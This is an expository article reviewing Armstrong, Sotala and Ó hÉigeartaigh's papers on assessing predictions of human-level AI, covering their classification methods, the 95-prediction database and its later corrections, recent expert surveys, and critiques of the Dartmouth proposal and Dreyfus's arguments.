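# Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh on famous AI predictions: their method, their findings and how both have held up

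## The two papers and their method for assessing a prediction

People have made predictions about human-level artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 1950, with some expecting it soon and others calling it impossible. Between 2012 and 2014, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published two papers on how far to trust such predictions. They use "AI" to mean a machine with human-comparable cognitive performance, which most people would now call artificial general intelligence (AGI).

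Armstrong, who had trained in mathematics and computational biochemistry, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Sotala was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI and was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), they examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and asked whether experts did any better than other people. The paper appeared in *Beyond AI: Artificial Dreams*, a volume from the University of West Bohemia in Pilsen. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they had thanked for advice, joined them as an author of the second paper. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) applied the same method to five well-known cases, starting with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference. They submitted it to the *Journal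 of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in March 2013, and it came out online on 25 April 2014.

Human-level AI would transform society and might be dangerous, so it matters when and how it arrives. But every claim about that is a prediction, and the predictions contradict each other. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted tools for telling which predictions are informative, and they wanted these to work on future predictions too, including ones outside AI.

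### What counts as a prediction

The 2014 paper defines a prediction as any falsifiable statement about future AI. The idea is that a prediction constrains expectations, so someone who believes it expects a different future from someone who doesn't. Statements that give dates qualify, as do conditional statements and claims of impossibility. For example, the law of conservation of energy predicts that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. Armstrong and Sotala restrict predictions to testable claims because evidence can eventually bring opponents to agree about them. They do not claim that untestable statements are meaningless.

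They sort predictions into four types. A timeline prediction gives a date for human-level AI or for a milestone on the way, such as Alan Turing's 1950 forecast that a machine would pass his conversational test by 2000. A scenario is a conditional claim, such as the economist Robin Hanson's 1994 argument that most ordinary people will lose their jobs if human-level AIs can be copied easily and cost little to run. A plan is a claim that some course of action will succeed, such as that scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer will produce an AI. The last type, issues and metastatements, covers obstacles, impossibility claims and generalisations about the whole field. An example is the physicist David Deutsch's claim that AI needs a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology.

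The papers also sort predictions by what supports them, and this second sorting does more of the work later on. There are six methods:

- A causal model predicts from what produces the outcome. Physics is the standard case: given the momentum, energy and charge of a system, one can work out its final state.
- A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is the most successful example.
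- The outside view groups a case with others and assumes that it follows their pattern. The inventor Ray Kurzweil noticed that many measures of computing grow exponentially, put AI in the same group, and concluded that AI would too.
- A philosophical argument reasons from concepts, often to the conclusion that AI is impossible or that some problem stands in its way.
- Expert judgement fills the gaps in an incomplete argument. Suppose an expert expects AI once computers reach a certain speed, and uses Moore's law to find the year. The law supplies the year, but readers still have to take the expert's word that this speed leads to AI.
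- Non-expert judgement does the same without the expertise. A famous physicist or chief executive talking about AI falls under this heading.

Most predictions mix several of these. The authors suggest that non-experts can guard against being impressed by a name by imagining that the same text came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If the text becomes more or less convincing, the name was influencing their judgment.

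### Finding the testable claim

The first tool has two parts, extracting a testable claim from the conclusion and looking for assumptions hidden in the argument. The authors apply both to an argument that the philosopher John Lucas published in 1961.

Lucas started from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. In any formal system that contains arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that amounts to "there is no proof of G in this system". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, which means that G is true. Lucas argued that a computer is a formal system of this kind, so there is a truth it cannot recognise, while a human can step outside the system and see that G is true. He concluded that AI is impossible.

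The conclusion is hard to test as stated, because it puts no limit on what a machine might do. The authors look for the intuition behind it and arrive at a weaker claim, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. They concede that Lucas might disown this version. They also warn against abusing the technique, since broadening an opponent's conclusion and narrowing one's own is an old debating trick, which Schopenhauer put first in his list of ways to win an argument.

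They note that humans are inconsistent, yet their reasoning doesn't collapse. Nobody has written down a human's Gödel sentence, so nobody knows whether humans would recognise it as true. Neither humans nor real programs are logically omniscient, meaning able to prove everything that follows from what they accept. Lucas therefore has to assume that a real program is more like an ideal, logically omniscient reasoner than like a person. Whether that assumption is right is a much narrower question than whether AI is possible.

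Finding the hidden assumption seems more useful than extracting a prediction, at least in this example. "Self-reference will be a problem" is so loose that it is hard to say what would count against it, whereas the hidden assumption gives the two sides something definite to disagree over. Extraction works better on an argument by Bruce Edmonds, who showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. Working out what this result forbids shows that it rules out almost nothing for AI, because an algorithm could still beat every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

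Narrowing a prediction's conclusion and exposing its assumptions both tend to leave it weaker than it first looked. A narrower conclusion is compatible with more futures, and once an assumption is exposed, the prediction doesn't apply where that assumption fails. But what remains is more likely to be true.

### The counterfactual resiliency check

This kind of analysis is hard to apply to non-causal models, because they don't explain why the trend should continue. For these models the authors devised the counterfactual resiliency check, in which one asks whether a model would still have held if history had gone slightly differently.

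Armstrong (2012) described the test in *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A model uses past trends T to derive a prediction P, and the real outcome is O. The test is to imagine a history in which T changes, and P with it, while O stays the same, or one in which O changes while T stays the same. These histories can draw on anything the model leaves out. If either is easy to imagine using ordinary knowledge of how the world works, there is reason to doubt the model.

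Hanson's model of economic growth does badly. Hanson treats the growth of human brains, hunting, agriculture and industry as a series of accelerations. He uses the gaps between them and the growth rate after each to predict another acceleration about three centuries after the industrial revolution, after which the economy would double every week or two. He argues that only workers who can be copied could cause this, meaning AI or emulations (simulated human brains).

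Armstrong finds that the inputs could easily have been different. A different climate could have long delayed agriculture, and richer crops could have sped it up. The ancient Greeks, who had mathematicians and toy steam engines, might have industrialised early. The outcome could also easily have been different. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been simple to preserve and slice, and emulations might have arrived in the 1960s or 1970s without any change in the history of economic growth.

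Moore's law does far better on this check. Armstrong imagines that silicon was scarce, that Intel went bankrupt early, or that photolithography was never discovered, and none of these changes clearly breaks the trend. The check does suggest that the law depends on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes, which nobody had stated as conditions. Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones, which hints at such a dependence.

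Commenters on Armstrong's post raised several objections, some of them good. One calculated that a Greek industrial revolution would shrink the gap between agriculture and industry from about 12,000 years to about 10,000, which might move Hanson's estimate by a decade, well within its margin of error. A critic therefore has to show both that an input could have been different and that the difference would change the prediction by an amount that matters. The commenter didn't address the fact that Hanson's model ties the next acceleration to the industrial revolution. Under that model, Greek industry would also have brought AI some two thousand years early, and it is far from obvious that it would have. Another commenter pointed out that farming began independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, after a couple of million years of hunting and gathering. If some common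 process lay behind that, the dates in Hanson's series are less accidental than they look.

The most fundamental objection is that people can imagine many things that are in fact impossible. If a counterfactual is plausible only because the critic finds it so, the whole test rests on the critic's opinion. A commenter who knew early engines well gave the example of steam power, which needed cheap coal and iron that could hold pressure. The Greeks had neither. The reply in the thread was that the test at least moves the argument forward, because a defender of the model must now give up the model, show that the counterfactual conflicts with it, or deny that the counterfactual would have changed anything.

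That fairly describes what the check can do, which is less than refuting a model. According to LessWrong's short reference entry *Counterfactual resiliency*, a model that fails the check must be flawed, but the papers are more careful. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of someone who believes that Protestantism was both a historical fluke and essential to the industrial revolution. This person cannot accept Hanson's model, but the conflict doesn't show whether the model or the person's view of history is wrong. It shows only that Hanson is committed to the view that Protestantism was either inevitable or unnecessary for the industrial revolution.

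Passing the check is also weaker evidence than it seems. Armstrong admits that some trivial change might have disrupted Moore's law, and that he cannot think of a counterfactual that breaks it partly because nobody knows what drives it. A trend can therefore pass because it is robust or because its causes are obscure, and the check cannot distinguish between the two. The long record of data supports Moore's law better than the counterfactuals do.

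### When experts do well

After all this, most predictions still depend somewhere on an expert's judgement. The psychologist James Shanteau had concluded in 1992 that the quality of expert performance depends mainly on the task. Both papers reproduce his list of the features that matter, which in plainer words runs as follows:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
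| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree on what they are looking at |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | the task is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
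| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem breaks into parts | the problem does not break into parts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

In his Singularity Summit talk *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong (2012) described feedback as "towering above all else" on this list. Judgement improves through correction. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, and after some hundreds of days knows roughly how much to trust a hunch. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein found that experts perform much worse when feedback is missing or late. Someone who predicted in 2012 that human-level AI would arrive in 2040 faced a 28-year wait for feedback, and had no earlier human-level AI to practise on.

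The authors therefore put AI timelines firmly on the side of the table linked to poor expert performance. The only feature they find clearly in the forecasters' favour is that people expect and allow errors. Some rows don't apply cleanly (for example, it is unclear whether a forecast about human-level AI concerns a thing or a behaviour), but the task is unique and experts disagree about it, both of which count against the forecasters.

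Individual experts can still move towards the left-hand column by breaking the problem into parts, publishing interim predictions that events will test sooner, or writing down their criteria as a simple model and using it to forecast, which is often more accurate than asking the expert directly. Armstrong and Sotala complain that surprisingly few experts do any of this. They list an unpublished 2007 manuscript by Armstrong himself among the predictions based only on the predictor's feelings.

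The authors see little hope of picking the right side when large groups of experts disagree. A good track record and a willingness to make unambiguous claims are some reason to trust an expert. But judging whether an expert has these qualities is usually subjective too, and there is no evidence that people are good at choosing between competing experts.

Shanteau's list is a reason to expect AI timelines to be unreliable, but it doesn't indicate whether they run early or late. When a member of the summit audience asked whether more uncertainty meant a later date, Armstrong replied that the uncertainty should grow in both directions. His own 80 per cent range was something like 5 to 100 years.

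### Grind and insight

The last tool is to ask whether a prediction assumes grind, which is progress that comes from applying more work and resources, or insight, which is progress that needs a new idea. The difference is one of degree, but it affects how well people can forecast. People predict grind reasonably well. Video games miss their release dates, but seldom by an absurd margin, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Moore's law is grind on a very large scale, where the efforts of many engineers average out into a fairly steady curve.

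Many AI timelines, in Armstrong's view, treat AI as a matter of grind when it depends on a new insight. The typical argument estimates when computers will match the brain on some measure, such as operations per second, and predicts AI for that year. The hardware estimate may be sound, but the argument doesn't explain how anyone gets from a fast enough computer to a mind. A forecast based on grind is only as good as its case that no new idea is missing, so Armstrong and his co-authors don't conclude that such forecasts are better in general. They think brain emulation is one of the few routes to AI for which someone has made that case convincingly, and even there the estimates of Armstrong's colleague Anders Sandberg span the whole century.

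Both papers used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs an insight whose timing nobody could predict. The hypothesis is a conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Both papers date it to 1885, but Bernhard Riemann published it in 1859. Armstrong and Sotala added P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Their only suggestion about timing was that the Riemann hypothesis, given its age, probably wasn't close to being solved.

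On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement certifying that the proof is correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

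The months before the proof mostly support the authors. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), posted on 10 August, reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, though it had made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The proof arrived 102 days after Anthropic's post. By 19 October, the date of Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), AI had proved a weaker version, which gave anyone following the subject good reason to shorten their estimate. So an insight may become somewhat foreseeable shortly before it arrives, once partial results start to appear, but that would not have helped anyone making a prediction in 2012.

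The proof fits the distinction between grind and insight less well. It took new ideas. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But Claude is a product of more computing power and engineering. If systems like it can supply ideas, then forecasting some insights partly becomes forecasting how good those systems will be, which can be done by extending trends.

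It is less clear that this carries over to whatever insights human-level AI might need. The Riemann hypothesis had an exact statement, and a computer could check a finished proof. Armstrong and Sotala had already noted that AI has no such statement, because nobody knows which insights it requires, whereas the Riemann hypothesis lacked only a proof. A single proof also can't test their claim that predictions of insight need wider error bars, which would take a collection of dated forecasts to score. There was little basis for predicting which of the two problems they named would be solved first. In 2012 they gave no reason to expect one before the other, and the second problem, P versus NP, was still open in early December 2026.

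## Judging forecasters as a group: the database of 95 predicted dates

Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people forecast human-level AI as badly as Shanteau's list suggests, using a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute. Wang and Potter searched the online literature and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. Of these, 95 give a date for human-level AI.

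### From predictions to dates

The 95 predictions came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year, its median estimate. When a predictor gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint, rounded down. When someone gave a year by which AI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's answer. A few people gave dates only for AI slightly below human level or for superintelligence. He used those dates unchanged, since the list held about as many of each.

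These rules leave a lot to judgement. AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, later revised the database. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" with someone who expects it "within about 100 years". The two probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule can put them 50 years apart. AI Impacts also tried its own rule, recording the year from which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not. The median prediction was 2037 under that rule and 2030 under Armstrong's.

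Armstrong and his co-authors reported five findings from the median estimates:

- Predictors disagree widely. The standard deviation is 26 years, and gaps of fifty years between two predictions are common.
- Many predictions put AI about 20 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 (34 per cent) fall 16 to 25 years after the predictor made them. So do 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39 per cent).
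- Experts and non-experts look alike. Besides clustering in the same place, the two groups have almost the same standard deviation, 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.
- The 15 failed predictions, whose dates had already passed, show a similar pattern to the rest.
- People do not tend to place AI at the end of their own lives.

The wide spread is the most secure of these findings. If two predictions are fifty years apart, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more. The true spread is also larger than 26 years, because Armstrong and colleagues left out the seven predictions beyond 2100 when they calculated that figure.

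The last finding concerns the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, named it in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of them (22 per cent) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many would fall in that range by chance. AI Impacts ran what seems a cleaner test, checking whether older people give shorter forecasts. If the law held, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 would predict AI in 50 years, and a 60-year-old with the same expectation would predict it in 20. In the revised database, the correlation between age and predicted time to AI is −0.017, practically zero.

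### The spreadsheet error

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. The public version of the database had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. It had eight columns for how the predictor reached the date, for example by a causal model, by the outside view or by "expert authority". The expert-authority label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers the 2012 paper gave for experts and non-experts. Sotala thought someone must have misread the column, and both authors agreed that the finding was an error.

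Grace took the label to mean that a prediction rested on an expert's unexplained intuition, whether the predictor's own or somebody else's. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on an expert's opinion could count as an expert. Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both work on AI, were listed as non-experts, while the journalist Brad Darrach was listed as an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, were listed as both because they had relied on authority for one prediction and on something else for another.

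Repeated names account for only a little over a tenth of the data, so they don't explain the whole result. Grace thought that the label and real expertise overlapped a fair amount, but not enough for the comparison to be much evidence about experts. The data do show that predictions based on authority resemble those based on something else. She didn't find this surprising, since Kurzweil gives much the same date whether or not he mentions hardware trends.

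Armstrong then supplied a replacement, using AI Impacts' edited data. It separates people who work specifically on AGI from other AI researchers, and gives the share of each group's predictions that fall in two ranges:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
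| All | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse" but saw a few patterns. AGI researchers are optimistic and resemble futurists, while the "others" are pessimistic. Every group except the "others" still prefers dates 10 to 25 years away, though the preference looks weak among AI researchers outside AGI.

The papers' best-known conclusion, that experts forecast AI no better than anyone else, therefore lost its main evidence. But the correction doesn't establish that experts forecast better. The table shows that the groups give different dates, not whose dates are more accurate. The original comparison couldn't have shown that either, because experts might be more accurate than non-experts while giving the same range of answers, as Armstrong and Sotala had conceded.

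For predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among other AI researchers and 2101 among the "others", although that last group had only six members. Two obvious explanations are that AGI researchers know something other people don't, or that people who already expect AI soon are more likely to go into AGI research. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* favours the second explanation but cannot rule out the first. If selection explains most of the gaps, the database as a whole is biased towards early dates, because AGI and AI researchers made 29 of its 41 predictions since 2000.

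### Failed predictions

Armstrong and Sotala argued that recent predictions probably share the faults of the failed ones, because the two groups have similar distributions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* raises the strong objection that short forecasts fail sooner than long ones, so the forecasts that have failed by any given date are bound to include too many short ones.

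Suppose that forecasters in 1980, 1990 and 2000 all split evenly between 10, 20 and 30 years, and that AI has not arrived by the end of 2010. Their forecasts fall due as follows:

| Year of forecast | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
| 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
| 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 |

Six of the nine forecasts have failed. Three of those were for 10 years, two for 20 and one for 30, whereas the full set has three of each. The failed forecasts average just under 17 years and the full set averages 20, even though nobody changed how they forecast.

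For the full set to match the failed forecasts, recent forecasters would have to make shorter forecasts than earlier ones did. In this example, forecasters in 2010 could bring the full set to 3:2:1 by adding six 10-year forecasts, three 20-year forecasts and no 30-year ones. The similarity that Armstrong and Sotala found is therefore evidence, if anything, that recent predictions differ from old ones, the opposite of what they concluded. The bias would be small if the predictions were short compared with the gaps between when people made them, but in the database both are around 20 years. With only 15 failed predictions, the similarity may also be partly luck.

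A direct comparison of old and new predictions gives their suspicion better support. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 place AI a similar number of years away. The shares of people predicting AI within any given number of years never differ by more than about 15 percentage points, a gap that could easily arise by chance. If the older methods were bad, this counts somewhat against the newer ones. But most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of each other, so they had little time to diverge. All six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of this happening by chance is about 1.6 per cent, the same as that of six coin tosses all landing heads.

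### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala describe a cynical explanation for the cluster around 20 years, which is that a forecast of that length makes a researcher's work look relevant but can't be proved wrong before their career ends. Some people may well think this way, but a forecaster could also keep answering "20 years" for decades without making any mistake.

Suppose that AI has the same chance p of arriving in each year until it arrives. The chance of still having no AI after 20 years is (1 − p)^20, which equals one half when p is about 3.4 per cent. Someone who believes this in 1970 gives 1990 as the median date. If 1990 comes without AI, the chance for each later year is still 3.4 per cent, so the same person then gives 2010. AI Impacts makes the general point that some reasonable beliefs about the date of AI look the same after time has passed.

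This defence requires the forecaster to be certain of the 3.4 per cent. A more realistic forecaster might have started in 1950 by treating yearly chances of 3.4 per cent and 1 per cent as equally likely, which gives a median wait of about 35 years. The chance of then going 60 years without AI is 12.5 per cent at the higher rate and about 55 per cent at the lower one. Because the long wait was more likely at the lower rate, the forecaster should by 2010 have cut the probability of the higher rate from 50 per cent to about 19 per cent and raised the median remaining wait to about 54 years.

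Progress in AI can have the opposite effect, by giving reason to think the yearly chance has risen. A forecaster who takes both into account can predict 20 years again only if the two effects roughly cancel.

The database is a poor place to look for people who did this, because it has few predictions from the middle of the period. It has only three between 1971 and 1992, as noted by Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation. Two are by Moravec and one is by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolate trends in computing power to the point where machines match the brain.

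### Whose predictions the database contains

AI Impacts' revision cut the 95 predictions to 65. The researchers removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, survey results recorded as single predictions, and some entries that weren't about human-level AI. They also added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. These changes left Armstrong's median estimate at 2030 and moved the mean from 2040 to 2046, so the duplicates had little effect on the typical date. How people came to be in the collection is a more serious problem.

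Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions come from three fairly narrow groups. The earliest AI scientists made 5 before 1971. Another 18 come from a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser gives the remainder as 29, but 65 minus 46 is 19.) Wang and Potter were working for MIRI, which had created LessWrong, where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. One of the futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser suspects that people with different contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different predictions.

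People who publish predictions are also unlikely to be typical of their field. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect early dates to be published more often. People like to publish surprising views, and those who expect AI within a decade have more reason to write about it than those who expect it in a century. If ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect AI by then will mention it, while the rest may have no reason to give a date. The original database made this bias worse by recording some predictions and ignoring their opposites. When Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass Turing's test by 2029, the database recorded Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's.

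Surveys avoid some of this, because people who agree to take part usually answer whether or not their view is exciting. AI Impacts compared seven sets of survey answers with public statements by similar people and found that the median dates in the surveys were about a decade later. The differences ranged from 2 years earlier to 23 years later, and the groups were only roughly matched.

The earliest known survey also suggests that the famous early optimists were not typical. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. In the results, published in 1973, only 27 per cent said within 20 years, while 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent said more than 50. Armstrong and Sotala had used this survey as a hint that people who publish predictions differ from the mainstream of their field. AI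 Impacts objected that this compared answers from the early 1970s with statements mostly from recent decades. Using only statements from before 1980 would make the difference larger, but there are only six of them.

### Surveys since 2016

Later surveys are far larger than the database and have a clearer sampling method. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues and were surveyed in autumn 2023. For one question, respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, each giving three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and her colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Although individual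 answers still varied widely, the average was more precise than in the previous round because more people had answered.

The same team had asked nearly the same question in 2016 and 2022. The year with a 50 per cent chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, and it then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year. Over that last year, forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later. Most of those tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years off, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, respondents seem to have changed their answers to the overall question much more than their forecasts for individual tasks.

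Small changes of wording matter even more. Half of the respondents gave the year in which they expected a 50 per cent chance, and the other half gave the probability for fixed years, such as 20 years ahead. The first version implied a median of 17 years and the second 34. Another random subset estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task. Their answer was 2116, almost 70 years later than the answer for tasks, though the two questions seem to describe nearly the same event.

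Grace and her colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to think about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. The gap is arguably better evidence against taking a single date literally than anything in the 95 predictions, because random assignment makes differences between respondents an unlikely cause.

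By spring 2026 experts' predicted dates had not moved much closer to the present, at least on one panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The panel included AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Both medians leave out the remaining 20 per cent chance that the panel does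 not agree by then, and would be later if they included it. However, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that both kinds of forecaster have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress.

Forecasts still depend heavily on who answers. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who had taken part in the group's open survey for 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. That is 20 years earlier than the expert panel's date, even though the bar is arguably higher. The gap is about as large as the one between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the old database.

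## Judging a plan or an argument: Dartmouth, Dreyfus, Searle and Omohundro

Readers can score a dated forecast once the date has passed, but they often have to judge a plan or a philosophical argument by its reasoning. Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge some famous cases as a reader of the time would have. The main obstacle is hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out tend to think the outcome was obvious all along, and they misremember their own predictions as better than they were. To counter this, the authors relied on the original text and what people knew when it appeared, and ignored anything the predictor said later.

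### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues proposed that ten people spend two months of the next summer studying AI (*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*). They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would try to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

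Armstrong and his co-authors classify the Dartmouth proposal as a plan that rests on expert judgement and an implicit outside view, and they think it was reasonable to believe it in 1955. The other two proposers were Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who helped design IBM's 701 computer. Some of the four had built working machines, so they had direct feedback about what computers could do. The four split the problem into parts and knew that trying every possible answer would be too slow. They were used to turning hard problems into simple models and then improving the models, and intelligence looked like another such problem. Computers already did arithmetic that had once required skilled people, and nobody had yet learned that parsing an English sentence would be much harder.

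A critic in 1955 could still have found weak points in the Dartmouth proposal. Philosophers had long described how complicated the mind is, and the early successes of formal models might have come on the easy part of the problem. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected it to think was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh judge the Dartmouth predictions plausible but very wrong, because every task was much harder than the proposers had claimed and none was complete even in 2014. But the proposers claimed only that a well-chosen group working for a summer could make "a significant advance" on "one or more" of the problems. That claim is hard to falsify, and the conference did start research in several subfields. The better evidence of overconfidence is outside the proposal. Muehlhauser cites a report that John McCarthy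 said in 2006 that the workshop hadn't met his expectations because AI was "harder than we thought". But by Armstrong and his colleagues' own rule, a recollection fifty years later shouldn't count. Their verdict seems too harsh on what the proposers wrote, though it seems right about what they hoped for.

It also needs updating. Language models now hold conversations in which people often can't tell them from humans, and in November 2026 an AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which surely counts as a problem once reserved for humans. Abstraction is harder to score because the proposers never defined it, but a system that contributes ideas to such a proof must be capable of some kinds. Whether machines have achieved self-improvement depends on how the term is read. A checkers program that learned from play had beaten a former Connecticut champion by 1965, but AI that builds its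 own successors still does so under human direction.

The timetable was still wrong, and the proposers' conjecture was only half right. Machines can simulate a great deal of intelligence, but nobody achieved this by describing language precisely. Engineers trained large neural networks on text, which is closer to another topic in the proposal, how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts. The proposers also wrote that the major obstacle was a shortage of good programs, not of machine capacity. But the language model LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and storing them at even one bit each would take about 5.5 million times the memory of an IBM 701. Perhaps a program could do the same with far less memory, but nobody has found out how.

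### Dreyfus's critique

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation and had got little more than a mechanical dictionary.

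Dreyfus explained the pattern by three things he thought people could do and programs could not: keep a vague awareness of background facts without attending to them, tell what is essential from what isn't, and tolerate ambiguity. His example was betting on horses. A horse's age, jockey and past results are usually enough to go on, but occasionally the race depends on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program would never finish checking every such fact, but if it ignored them all it would sometimes miss one that mattered. Language raises a similar problem, because each word's meaning depends on the surrounding words, whose meanings are just as unsettled.

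Armstrong and his colleagues call these predictions astoundingly prescient for 1965 and say Dreyfus was right for the right reasons. But they think readers at the time had good grounds for doubt, since he had no expertise in AI and was contradicting people who did. Muehlhauser tentatively disagrees. He found the arguments clear enough that he would probably have believed them in 1965, though he admits he can't know how the paper reads to someone who hasn't seen the next fifty years.

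The experts were also less united than this suggests. Shannon, one of the Dartmouth proposers, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a type of computer that did not yet exist, and Dreyfus quoted him. Other insiders were hostile to Dreyfus. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he accused Dreyfus of reviving an "old game of generating curious arguments".

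The authors mainly criticise Dreyfus for overstating his case. He thought that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that nobody could work directly towards intelligent machines until they had "non-digital automata". By 2014 digital computers could beat any human at chess and had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus on this point, arguing that by "digital computer" he meant one programmed in the style of GOFAI, or "good old-fashioned AI", which relied on logic and hand-written symbols. Such loose usage was common at the time. Dreyfus conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain, but he dismissed this as useless in practice because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take far too long. He also wrote that machines capable of everyday, informal tasks "could not be digital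 computers". If he had objected only to a style of programming, he would have had no reason to recommend a different kind of machine.

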